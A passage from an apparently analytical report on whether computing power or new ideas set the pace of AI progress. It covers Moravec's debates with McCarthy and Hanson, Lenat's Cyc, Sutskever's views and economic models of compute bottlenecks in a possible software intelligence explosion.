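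More computing power might still have helped someone find one, since a researcher who waits two days for each picture can test very few versions of a program. McCarthy conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase". He could say this and still deny that computing power sets the pace, because researchers might need both faster machines and the missing ideas.

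McCarthy also distrusted lessons from animals. Moravec had noted that all modern animals of more than a few cells have nerve nets. McCarthy replied that this is no argument for building machines out of neural nets, because engineers can reach designs that evolution can't, though he allowed that he might have misread the passage. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, so Moravec's example now looks well chosen, but McCarthy's objection to the inference still holds. Another of McCarthy's remarks supports Moravec. He thought that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lowest forms of life, perhaps on cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. If so, getting from simple animals to clever ones took a fairly small part of that time.

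### Programs that did not know enough

Hanson's objection in 1998 concerned missing knowledge rather than missing theory. If a program fails because it has too little information about the world, a faster computer will only produce the same wrong answer sooner, so there is no reason to expect progress on such problems to follow improvements in hardware.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and two other founders of the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to build full intelligence from only the conscious part of human thought. He said that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes (trillions of bytes) of accumulated knowledge.

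Hanson asked whether acquiring those terabytes would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec never quite answered. He said that bigger AI systems would need much more "attention to detail, experimentation and data gathering" than anyone had yet put in, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would do the work, because each small improvement would help to sell robots. He thus suggested who might pay for the knowledge, but conceded that acquiring it would be an expense separate from hardware.

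Duch's example of Japan's Fifth Generation project fits the knowledge view, because somebody has to supply the facts and rules a machine reasons from, however fast it draws inferences. He called speed "just one necessary condition" and thought the other was the proper structure of the machine. In chess the structure is fairly simple, a branching diagram of positions and a guided search through it. He wrote that Go is harder and everyday thinking is harder still.

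Moravec's main reply, that computers were still far less powerful than brains, doesn't address this point. He also pointed to the progress of mobile robots, but a robot can follow a road without knowing much about the world, so this is another field where we would expect computing power to matter most. Duch's evidence is also thin. He wrote only one sentence about the Fifth Generation project, and a project can fail for many reasons besides a lack of knowledge.

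### Cyc and the price of common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat put the knowledge view to a much longer test. He came to it through a program that worked by trial and error. AM, the Automated Mathematician of his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for creating and judging new ones. It reportedly hit on prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then drifted into elementary arithmetic and ran out of tasks with a high enough score. Lenat later explained why. Each discovery had drawn on about two dozen rules, and each rule had a hand in about two dozen discoveries, so

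discoveries × 24 ≈ rules × 24

and AM could make only about as many discoveries as it had rules. When Lenat added rules it revived for a while. A faster computer would merely have brought it to a standstill sooner.

Its successor, Eurisko, could also search for new rules. According to the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*, it ran across dozens of computers and found possibilities that people had missed, but it still needed human judgement. Lenat decided that machines needed common sense, and in 1984 he began writing it down in a system called Cyc.

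Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why he saw no alternative. If the police arrested the demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "they advocated violence", it means the demonstrators. Lenat believed that statistics about words could not settle such cases, but that anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can do so easily. So a program needs knowledge before it can read, but can't gather much knowledge until it can read. He thought machine learning had the same problem, because people and machines learn "at the fringe" of what they already know.

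Lenat's solution was to write roughly a million everyday facts and rules by hand, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The plan was for Cyc to then start collecting the rest in the mid-1990s, by reading and learning. Lenat wrote that he had known from the start that success was unlikely.

By 1995 the team had put in a person-century of work and entered roughly a million rules, and it had found parts of the design by trial and error. At first the team gave every statement a number for how certain it was. But dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the scheme became unmanageable. The team switched to treating each statement as true by default and comparing arguments for and against it. It also had to sort its statements into contexts, because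 a statement that is true in one context can be false in another. For example, you can usually see another person's nose, but not in total darkness. These trials took people a great deal of time, and a faster computer would probably have shortened few of them.

According to the IT History Society, Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, though others report his labour estimate as 1,000 person-years or more. By his death in 2023, he and his colleagues had spent over 2,000 person-years on Cyc and written more than 25 million rules, a hundred times as many as he had estimated.

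Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. But the company behind Cyc still prepared the system for each new job by interviewing experts and going through documents, more than twenty years after Lenat had expected it to begin learning for itself.

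Liu's *Cyc* puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Lenat had also expected Cyc to conduct scientific experiments on its own, according to an extract from the same essay reprinted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). The company kept much of its work secret, so outsiders could not test Cyc properly, but a system that had started to educate itself would have been hard to hide for decades.

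People who admired Lenat drew different lessons. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argued that getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done", because the language models of 2023 lacked it despite their apparent success.

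The result is strong evidence against the idea that a critical mass of handwritten rules will let a machine start learning on its own. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that knowledge was the limit, since Lenat may have chosen too slow a way of supplying it. If a rule takes up 100 bytes, Cyc's first million rules come to 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a terabyte. At one person-century per million rules, typing in a single terabyte would take a million person-years. Lenat would have objected that some rules are worth far more than others. Cyc had one rule that different professions rarely overlap, and with a list of a thousand occupations it replaced about a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Even so, people typing in rules could not have come close to supplying Moravec's terabytes.

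Language models got their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, and they now easily handle sentences like the one about the demonstrators. Statistics could settle such cases after all, on a scale that was impractical in 1984. Training the models took a great deal of computing power, as well as a good learning method and the text that people had put online. This need for computing power weakens Hanson's distinction between fields that lack computing power and fields that lack knowledge, since a field may lack knowledge only because its computers are still too slow to learn it.

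### The alchemy dispute

Once machines learned from data, people who thought ideas were missing began to criticise how researchers chose learning methods. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google spoke at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which was honouring a paper he had written with Ben Recht. He said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Bownds, 2018) excerpts an article by the journalist Matthew Hutson that reports the criticism in more detail. Rahimi said that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and that they had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. François Chollet, also at Google, told Hutson that people relied on "folklore and magic spells".

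Rahimi criticized almost exactly the approach Moravec had recommended, though he did not deny that the methods worked. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) adds that the alchemists apparently made many significant practical discoveries too, and compares machine learning with cryptography before cryptography had a mathematical theory.

Trial and error has a more specific weakness, which several machine learning researchers documented around the same time. Some published improvements came entirely from more careful tuning, which means running a method repeatedly with different settings, and disappeared when somebody tuned the older method equally well. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100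 runs about 2.5 points above it. A team that runs its own method 100 times and its rival's 10 times, then compares the best scores, will therefore tend to report an improvement of about one point even though the methods are equally good.

More computing power makes this error larger unless the team divides it evenly between the two methods. Some of those researchers argued in 2018 that weak experimental standards had slowed progress in some areas. If so, a count of experiments overstates how much a field is learning, and better comparisons could speed up progress without new computers or deep theory.

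Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, thought Rahimi was both wrong and insulting. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. Blaming engineers for the lack of a theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", the physicists who later worked out the theory of heat and energy.

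These examples count against McCarthy's expectation that breakthroughs in theory would come first. They are weaker support for Moravec, because they don't show that the inventors needed a vast number of trials. An instrument maker, for example, can discover the telescope by holding up two lenses.

LeCun's best evidence came from his own field. He said machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked very well in many situations. Training a network means adjusting it to reduce its errors, and mathematicians could not prove that this process would arrive at a good solution. So researchers turned to methods that came with proofs, and LeCun compared them to a man who looks for his lost keys under the street light because he can see better there. On this account, the delay came from researchers' preference for methods they could analyse,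 not from a missing idea or a lack of computing power.

The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever gives a different account of the 1990s, in which people had good ideas but the computers of the time allowed only very small demonstrations, which "did not convince anyone". The two accounts are compatible, because a small demonstration is easy to dismiss and the lack of a proof gives people a reason to dismiss it. But if Sutskever is right, larger computers would have ended the argument earlier.

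### Back to research, with bigger computers

Sutskever thinks the situation has reversed since the 1990s. He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the current boom in neural networks, and was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he roughly divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now another age of research.

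Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He said that in the age of scaling, companies relied on pre-training, in which a neural network learns from as much text as possible. More data and computing power reliably gave better results, so pre-training was a low-risk investment and everyone did the same thing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

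He thinks models lack the ability to generalise, or to apply what they have learned to new situations. He described a model that fixes a programming bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He compared the models of 2025 to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though the models were an even more extreme case. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

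Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, so he isn't very impressed that a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But our ancestors didn't need algebra or computer programming. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, he concludes that they "might have just better machine learning, period". The argument has a gap, because mathematics may use older abilities such as language and a sense of space. Still, it gives some reason to think there is a better way of learning for researchers to find.

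He mentioned one possible obstacle, that neurons may do more computing than we think. The brain estimates earlier in this report show how much depends on that. Sixteen years is about 5 × 10⁸ seconds. At Moravec's figure of roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs 5 × 10²² operations in that time, a two-hundredth of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. People would then be learning with far less computation than the models, as well as far less data, and the models' learning method would be the problem. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total is 5 × 10²⁵, five times the training run. In that case people may learn better from less data partly because they do more computing on each piece of it, which is much closer to what Moravec would say.

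The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that three days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He expects researchers to look for the missing part by trial and error rather than deduce it from first principles, a return to the research before 2020 that he described as "Let's try this and this and this". Moravec would not have objected to that method, but Sutskever thinks researchers now have enough computing power to test most new ideas and too few ideas worth testing. If he is right, more computing power would let them test those ideas sooner, but they would then run out of things to try, as Lenat's AM did.

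Sutskever also distinguishes this from ideas that merely save computation. One example is a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether things are going well, as a chess player knows that losing a piece was a mistake without finishing the game. He expects it to make learning from reward more efficient, but thinks the same things could be done without it, "just more slowly". More computing power can substitute for an idea of that kind, but he claims that it cannot do so for generalisation.

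If that claim is right, a model trained with the same learning method and a hundred times more computing power should get better at what it has practised but still learn unfamiliar tasks much less efficiently than a person. The compute view does not predict this. Companies rarely run this test, because they change their methods and add computing power at the same time. When a new model then does much better on unfamiliar problems, each side can cite the result as support.

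SSI is a less direct test. If it built a system that learns as people do before rivals with larger research budgets did, ideas would look like the scarcer input. Outsiders can't yet judge how likely that is. Sutskever told Patel that he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances make them hard to discuss in detail. As the founder of a company that sells no product, he also has an obvious interest in investors believing that ideas matter more than size.

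## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power

A research group with a fixed budget has to divide it between people and computers. If computing power sets the pace of AI, as Moravec believed, most of the money should go to computers. This is why Hanson asked about firing most AI researchers and giving their computers to the rest.

Moravec objected that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson answered that the plan would still be a good bargain by Moravec's own logic, because if 1% of the researchers kept 10% of the money, each could have ten times as much computing power as before. Moravec didn't say whether he would accept. He expected competition between companies to find the best balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". Four days later he sent a small model of his own.

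### Four budgets for full AI

In Moravec's model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and the same money buys twice the power each year after that. An AI with full human performance needs 10⁸ MIPS, a million times more, which takes about 20 doublings. So 1,000 researchers with a workstation each, costing $200 million a year in total, reach full AI in year 20. Moravec then considered a case in which some of the researchers are dismissed and their share of the computing power goes to those who remain.

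| Researchers | Power per researcher | Full AI, by Moravec's count | Power per researcher if saved salaries buy computers too | Full AI in that case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 | 1 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | 3 | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | 15 | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | 199 | Year 12.4 |

The last two columns correct a slip. Moravec wrote that firing half the researchers would free the money to double the computing power of the others, but handing over the dismissed researchers' workstations already does that. Their salaries, another $50 million a year, remain unspent. Spending them as well brings full AI forward by a year at most, because salaries were half of the original budget and can therefore do no more than double the computing power. (Moravec also rounded the last date up from 13.4.)

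The dates follow from the compute requirement alone. Full AI arrives when one researcher's computer reaches 10⁸ MIPS, provided that somebody has made all the necessary discoveries by then. A small team would find it very hard to make those discoveries in time. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, while ten people working for 14 years put in 140. The ten would also have far less computation for their experiments. Pooling gives each researcher a bigger computer but doesn't increase the field's total computing power. Since that power doubles every year, the field's total computation by year 14 is only about a sixty-fourth of what it would be by year 20.

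Anyone who believes in trial and error should therefore expect the small team to fail. Moravec expected this too, because he thought ten researchers could not get through enough trials in so short a time. Information technology had advanced quickly, he wrote, because hundreds of thousands of people had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones, many of them by luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and few applications would justify that cost until prices had fallen for several more years.

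This concession means computing power can set the pace only while the field also has enough researchers trying ideas that each have a small chance of working. Moravec gave no figure for how many are enough.

Hanson replied that the model was a start but needed a "production function", an economist's formula for how much output a given set of inputs will produce. Here it would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any machine speed, so a planner could work out when to hire people and when to wait for better hardware. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. By Moravec's figures, a million people could do the 20,000 years of work in about a week. In practice, many of them would try the same thing, and most would need results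 that others had not yet finished.

### A ceiling for a team of any size

The recent debate uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, K is experiment compute, and the output is the pace at which AI software improves. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters at the present mix of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) reflects how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, like taxis and taxi drivers, and if it is above 1, they are substitutes. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that minimises its costs will use 0.5% more compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

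When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. Then L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 1/2 and ρ = −0.2, this is (1/2)^(−5), or 32. An unlimited supply of researchers would make software improve 32 times as fast as it does today, and going any faster would take more compute. The next table shows the pace for larger teams, still with fixed compute and a = 1/2.

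| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

The column for a thousandfold increase is the relevant one if AI systems take over research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems could do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and less than four times as fast if it is −0.5.

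Even these figures slightly overstate what the artificial workforce could achieve, because it runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If half the chips ran the artificial researchers, K and every ceiling in the table would be halved. The formula also leaves out the time spent waiting for results. A large training run can take three months or more, and a team that needs the result before it can plan the next run can't speed it up by hiring more people.

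The ceiling also depends heavily on a. If a company divides its money well between the two inputs, a equals labour's share of research spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

### Factories and laboratories

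The height of the ceiling matters most for what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over improving AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates while the stock of computers stays the same. Because this process adds labour but no chips, a low ceiling would severely limit it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' case. It begins with the discovery claim, that researchers have to find working methods through experiments. Good researchers can make better use of the compute for those experiments, but only up to a point. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out, and each new one takes more experiments than the last. The sceptics conclude that with a fixed number of chips, progress must eventually slow, however many researchers there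 are.

Epoch AI's researchers acknowledged that there was no good estimate of how well insight can replace experiments in AI research, but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements. They cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that with such an elasticity any software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The ceiling alone isn't enough to establish this, because efficiency could still improve more than tenfold at five times today's pace. The argument also requires discoveries to become harder, so that the faster pace doesn't last.

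Tom Davidson wrote the Forethought note as a reply, shortly after he and Daniel Eth published a report arguing that a software explosion might happen. He thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research because studies of them typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. In a survey Davidson mentions, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if a company's median researchers all became as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but six is slightly above the maximum speed-up that a ρ of −0.4 allows even with unlimited researchers, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

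He also notes that labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods than short ones. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because people gradually invent methods of production to suit the inputs they have. A laboratory that suddenly gained a million researchers might not know what to do with them at first, but if the researchers thought fast enough, they could reorganise its work within days or weeks. As an extreme case, Davidson imagines infinitely many AI systems doing the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so that they need no computing power for experiments. Labour can therefore replace experiments in principle, but the AI systems would themselves run on chips and would presumably do far more calculation than the experiment they were replacing.

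In his most important argument, Davidson estimates the ceiling first and infers ρ from it. With unlimited researchers, he says, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. Most of this has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a first measurement of part of the benefit from better experiments. The best AI model tested chose its experiments well enough to match the best human attempts with less than half the compute, on tasks that need only one GPU. That is far short of a factor of 30. Davidson's figure rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic who finds a ceiling of 5 believable has no reason to accept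 his range for ρ.

His last argument is that there may be several separate routes to better AI, whereas the production function treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input. Companies might learn from small experiments, improve the tools and instructions around a finished model, or have models produce better training data. Scarce compute would prevent a software explosion, as the sceptics expect, only if it blocked all of these routes.

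Davidson concluded that compute would probably not hold back an explosion in its early stages. He wrote that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give much the same predictions until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. The table suggests that the difference appears sooner, since at a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2. He gave a 10–40% chance that software improvements could have the same effect as a hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute in less than a year, with no new hardware. He wasn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagreed about the outcome.

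### Two answers from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the fact that a company which minimises its costs will respond to prices in a way that reveals the elasticity:

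ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, the company will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee as before, and compute's share of its budget will fall. If the elasticity is 2.58, it will use six times as much, and compute's share will rise.

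Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes and means that scarce compute does not put a ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because a company with larger models may need larger experiments. They replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also running more large experiments.

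Both versions describe the same spending but compare it with different prices. Over the decade, the price of one FLOP fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper, it is probably using it to replace something else. If the share grows even though the thing is getting more expensive, the company probably can't do without it.

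Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

Their weakest number is research compute. They had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimates would not change, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Fixing research compute at a third of training compute also means that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, never changes. Once the calculation also holds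 training compute fixed, only the number of employees can vary with prices. The −0.10 therefore reflects how little headcount responded to the relative price of compute.

The first estimate isn't very stable either. The paper calls the results of its robustness checks qualitatively similar, but one check, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, though with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, both estimates are close to the original ones, at 2.30 and −0.01.

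The equation may also leave out some causes. For example, a general improvement in how AI researchers work could raise their wages and also let each of them use more compute, which would look like substitution in the data even if there was none. To check for this, Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using wages in each company's local area, which a discovery in AI is unlikely to affect, and the results barely changed.

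Even a perfect estimate of this kind would mainly describe human researchers. The study assumes that AI systems did no research before 2025, and it treats all employees as interchangeable. It can't show how computing power would limit a workforce that keeps getting faster and more capable.

### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what the elasticity implies for an explosion. In their model the quality of software, A, improves at the rate

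dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the output of the production function and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if discoveries get harder as software improves, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel hinder each other. Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more of them, so labour grows along with A.

If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually holds F constant, and progress explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

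Davidson objects that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as it doesn't make the models in those experiments more capable. Labour and experiments would then both grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so F would also grow in proportion to A, and the condition for an explosion would become φ + λ > 1 whatever the elasticity is.

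The return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), combines λ and φ in a single number. If r is 2, doubling research effort quadruples software efficiency. When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Explosion if experiments stay equally expensive | Explosion if better software makes them cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with labour a third of spending | r above 3 | r above 1 |
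| Below 1 | Almost never | r above 1 |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. These estimates are based on historical data and are very uncertain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had also found that r could exceed 1, though the evidence was mixed. If 1.2 to 1.9 is right, every case in the last column leads to an explosion, but only the first case in the middle column does. In that case, the amount of computing power a useful experiment needs matters more than the elasticity that Epoch AI and Davidson had focused on.

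A sceptic can reply that small experiments on old models soon stop being useful. On this view, the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs keep growing. Better software makes both more productive to the same degree, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change.

Davidson gives two answers to the sceptic. First, researchers may be able to predict how a method will perform at full size from tests on smaller and smaller models. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, although the sceptic's argument implies that it should have. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. The second answer is a good argument against the extreme view that researchers are useless without such experiments.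 But the leading companies may have kept up their own supply of compute by acquiring a growing share of the world's chips, and the evidence that progress stayed steady is rough.

By September 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. Davidson and Eth, writing with Chan and others, call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. They say nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but accept that a software explosion looks impossible if they do.

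### Asking managers and running trials

Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate of the elasticity since. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list no later ones. Ideally, they write, AI companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

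The survey would probably reveal little about the elasticity. With a = 1/2, doubling the researchers while keeping compute fixed makes progress 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. Managers are unlikely to guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times the researchers, the three figures are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, and a trial might be able to distinguish them. Few companies would hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but a company could run ten times as many AI agents.

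Other researchers have suggested testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. That would address the question that divides Davidson from the sceptics, but testing a method at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. The same researchers also want to know how much past software progress came from better data, because more researchers using the same chips might not be able to keep supplying it.

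Cunningham and colleagues also tried to assess the feedback from AI to AI research without knowing the elasticity. They start from estimates that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, those 7 points have to triple research effort, so research productivity has to rise by roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise at about 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. At that rate, 7 points multiply research productivity by about 1.9, so the feedback is too weak for progress to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

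This conclusion depends heavily on the starting figures. One estimate in their own list, which covers all the software used to build a model, not only the first stage of training, has efficiency growing tenfold a year. That would add about 15 points, and even at 9% per point, research productivity would more than triple. The 9% figure is also for companies whose computing power is still growing fast. If labour and compute are complements, the gain per point will shrink as AI researchers multiply on a fixed number of chips. How quickly it shrinks depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

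## How much past progress came from computing power

Nobody has measured how well researchers can replace computing power, but the history of the field may show which of the two has mattered more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

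### The bitter lesson and a better one

Sutton took his examples from four fields. In chess, the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, helped by programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, entrants that used special knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, neural networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

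His explanation is that computers improve little during a typical research project, so a researcher who wants results soon does best by building in what people already know. This always helps at first. But over a longer period computers become vastly more powerful, and search and learning can use all the extra power, while programs built on human knowledge stop improving.

Sutton's argument differs slightly from Moravec's. Sutton says which methods win as computers improve, but not how many trials it takes to find them, and some of his winners were clearly ideas, such as treating speech as a statistical process. He also chose only successes, so his list leaves out Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had plenty of speed but didn't succeed. His examples do show that ideas were far more useful in the long run if they could make use of extra computing power.

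The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that learning methods still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the work. Image-labelling networks were a celebrated success of learning, but people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this too would make training many times more expensive. Brooks also mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. A bigger set of labelled pictures might fix that, but then people would be supplying the knowledge through the labels. He thought the real lesson was to count the total cost of a solution, including human work and electricity.

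Brooks expected slower progress in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. So far companies have compensated by buying many more chips. Brooks's first objection has also weakened somewhat. Samuel Albanie, for example, had spent months at Oxford designing vision networks with clever built-in assumptions, but in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute outperformed them. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) calls the view he then adopted the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He takes Moravec's 1998 claim that AI improves at the pace of researchers' hardware as a guide to the next few years, and he doesn't expect a plateau because much larger computers are on order.

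Albanie's experience is good evidence that scale can beat cleverness, but it can't show how much of the field's progress came from scale. To measure that, someone has to change the computer while keeping the program the same, or vice versa.

### Old chess programs on new computers

This is easiest to try in chess, because old programs still run and the Elo rating system puts all players on one scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%.

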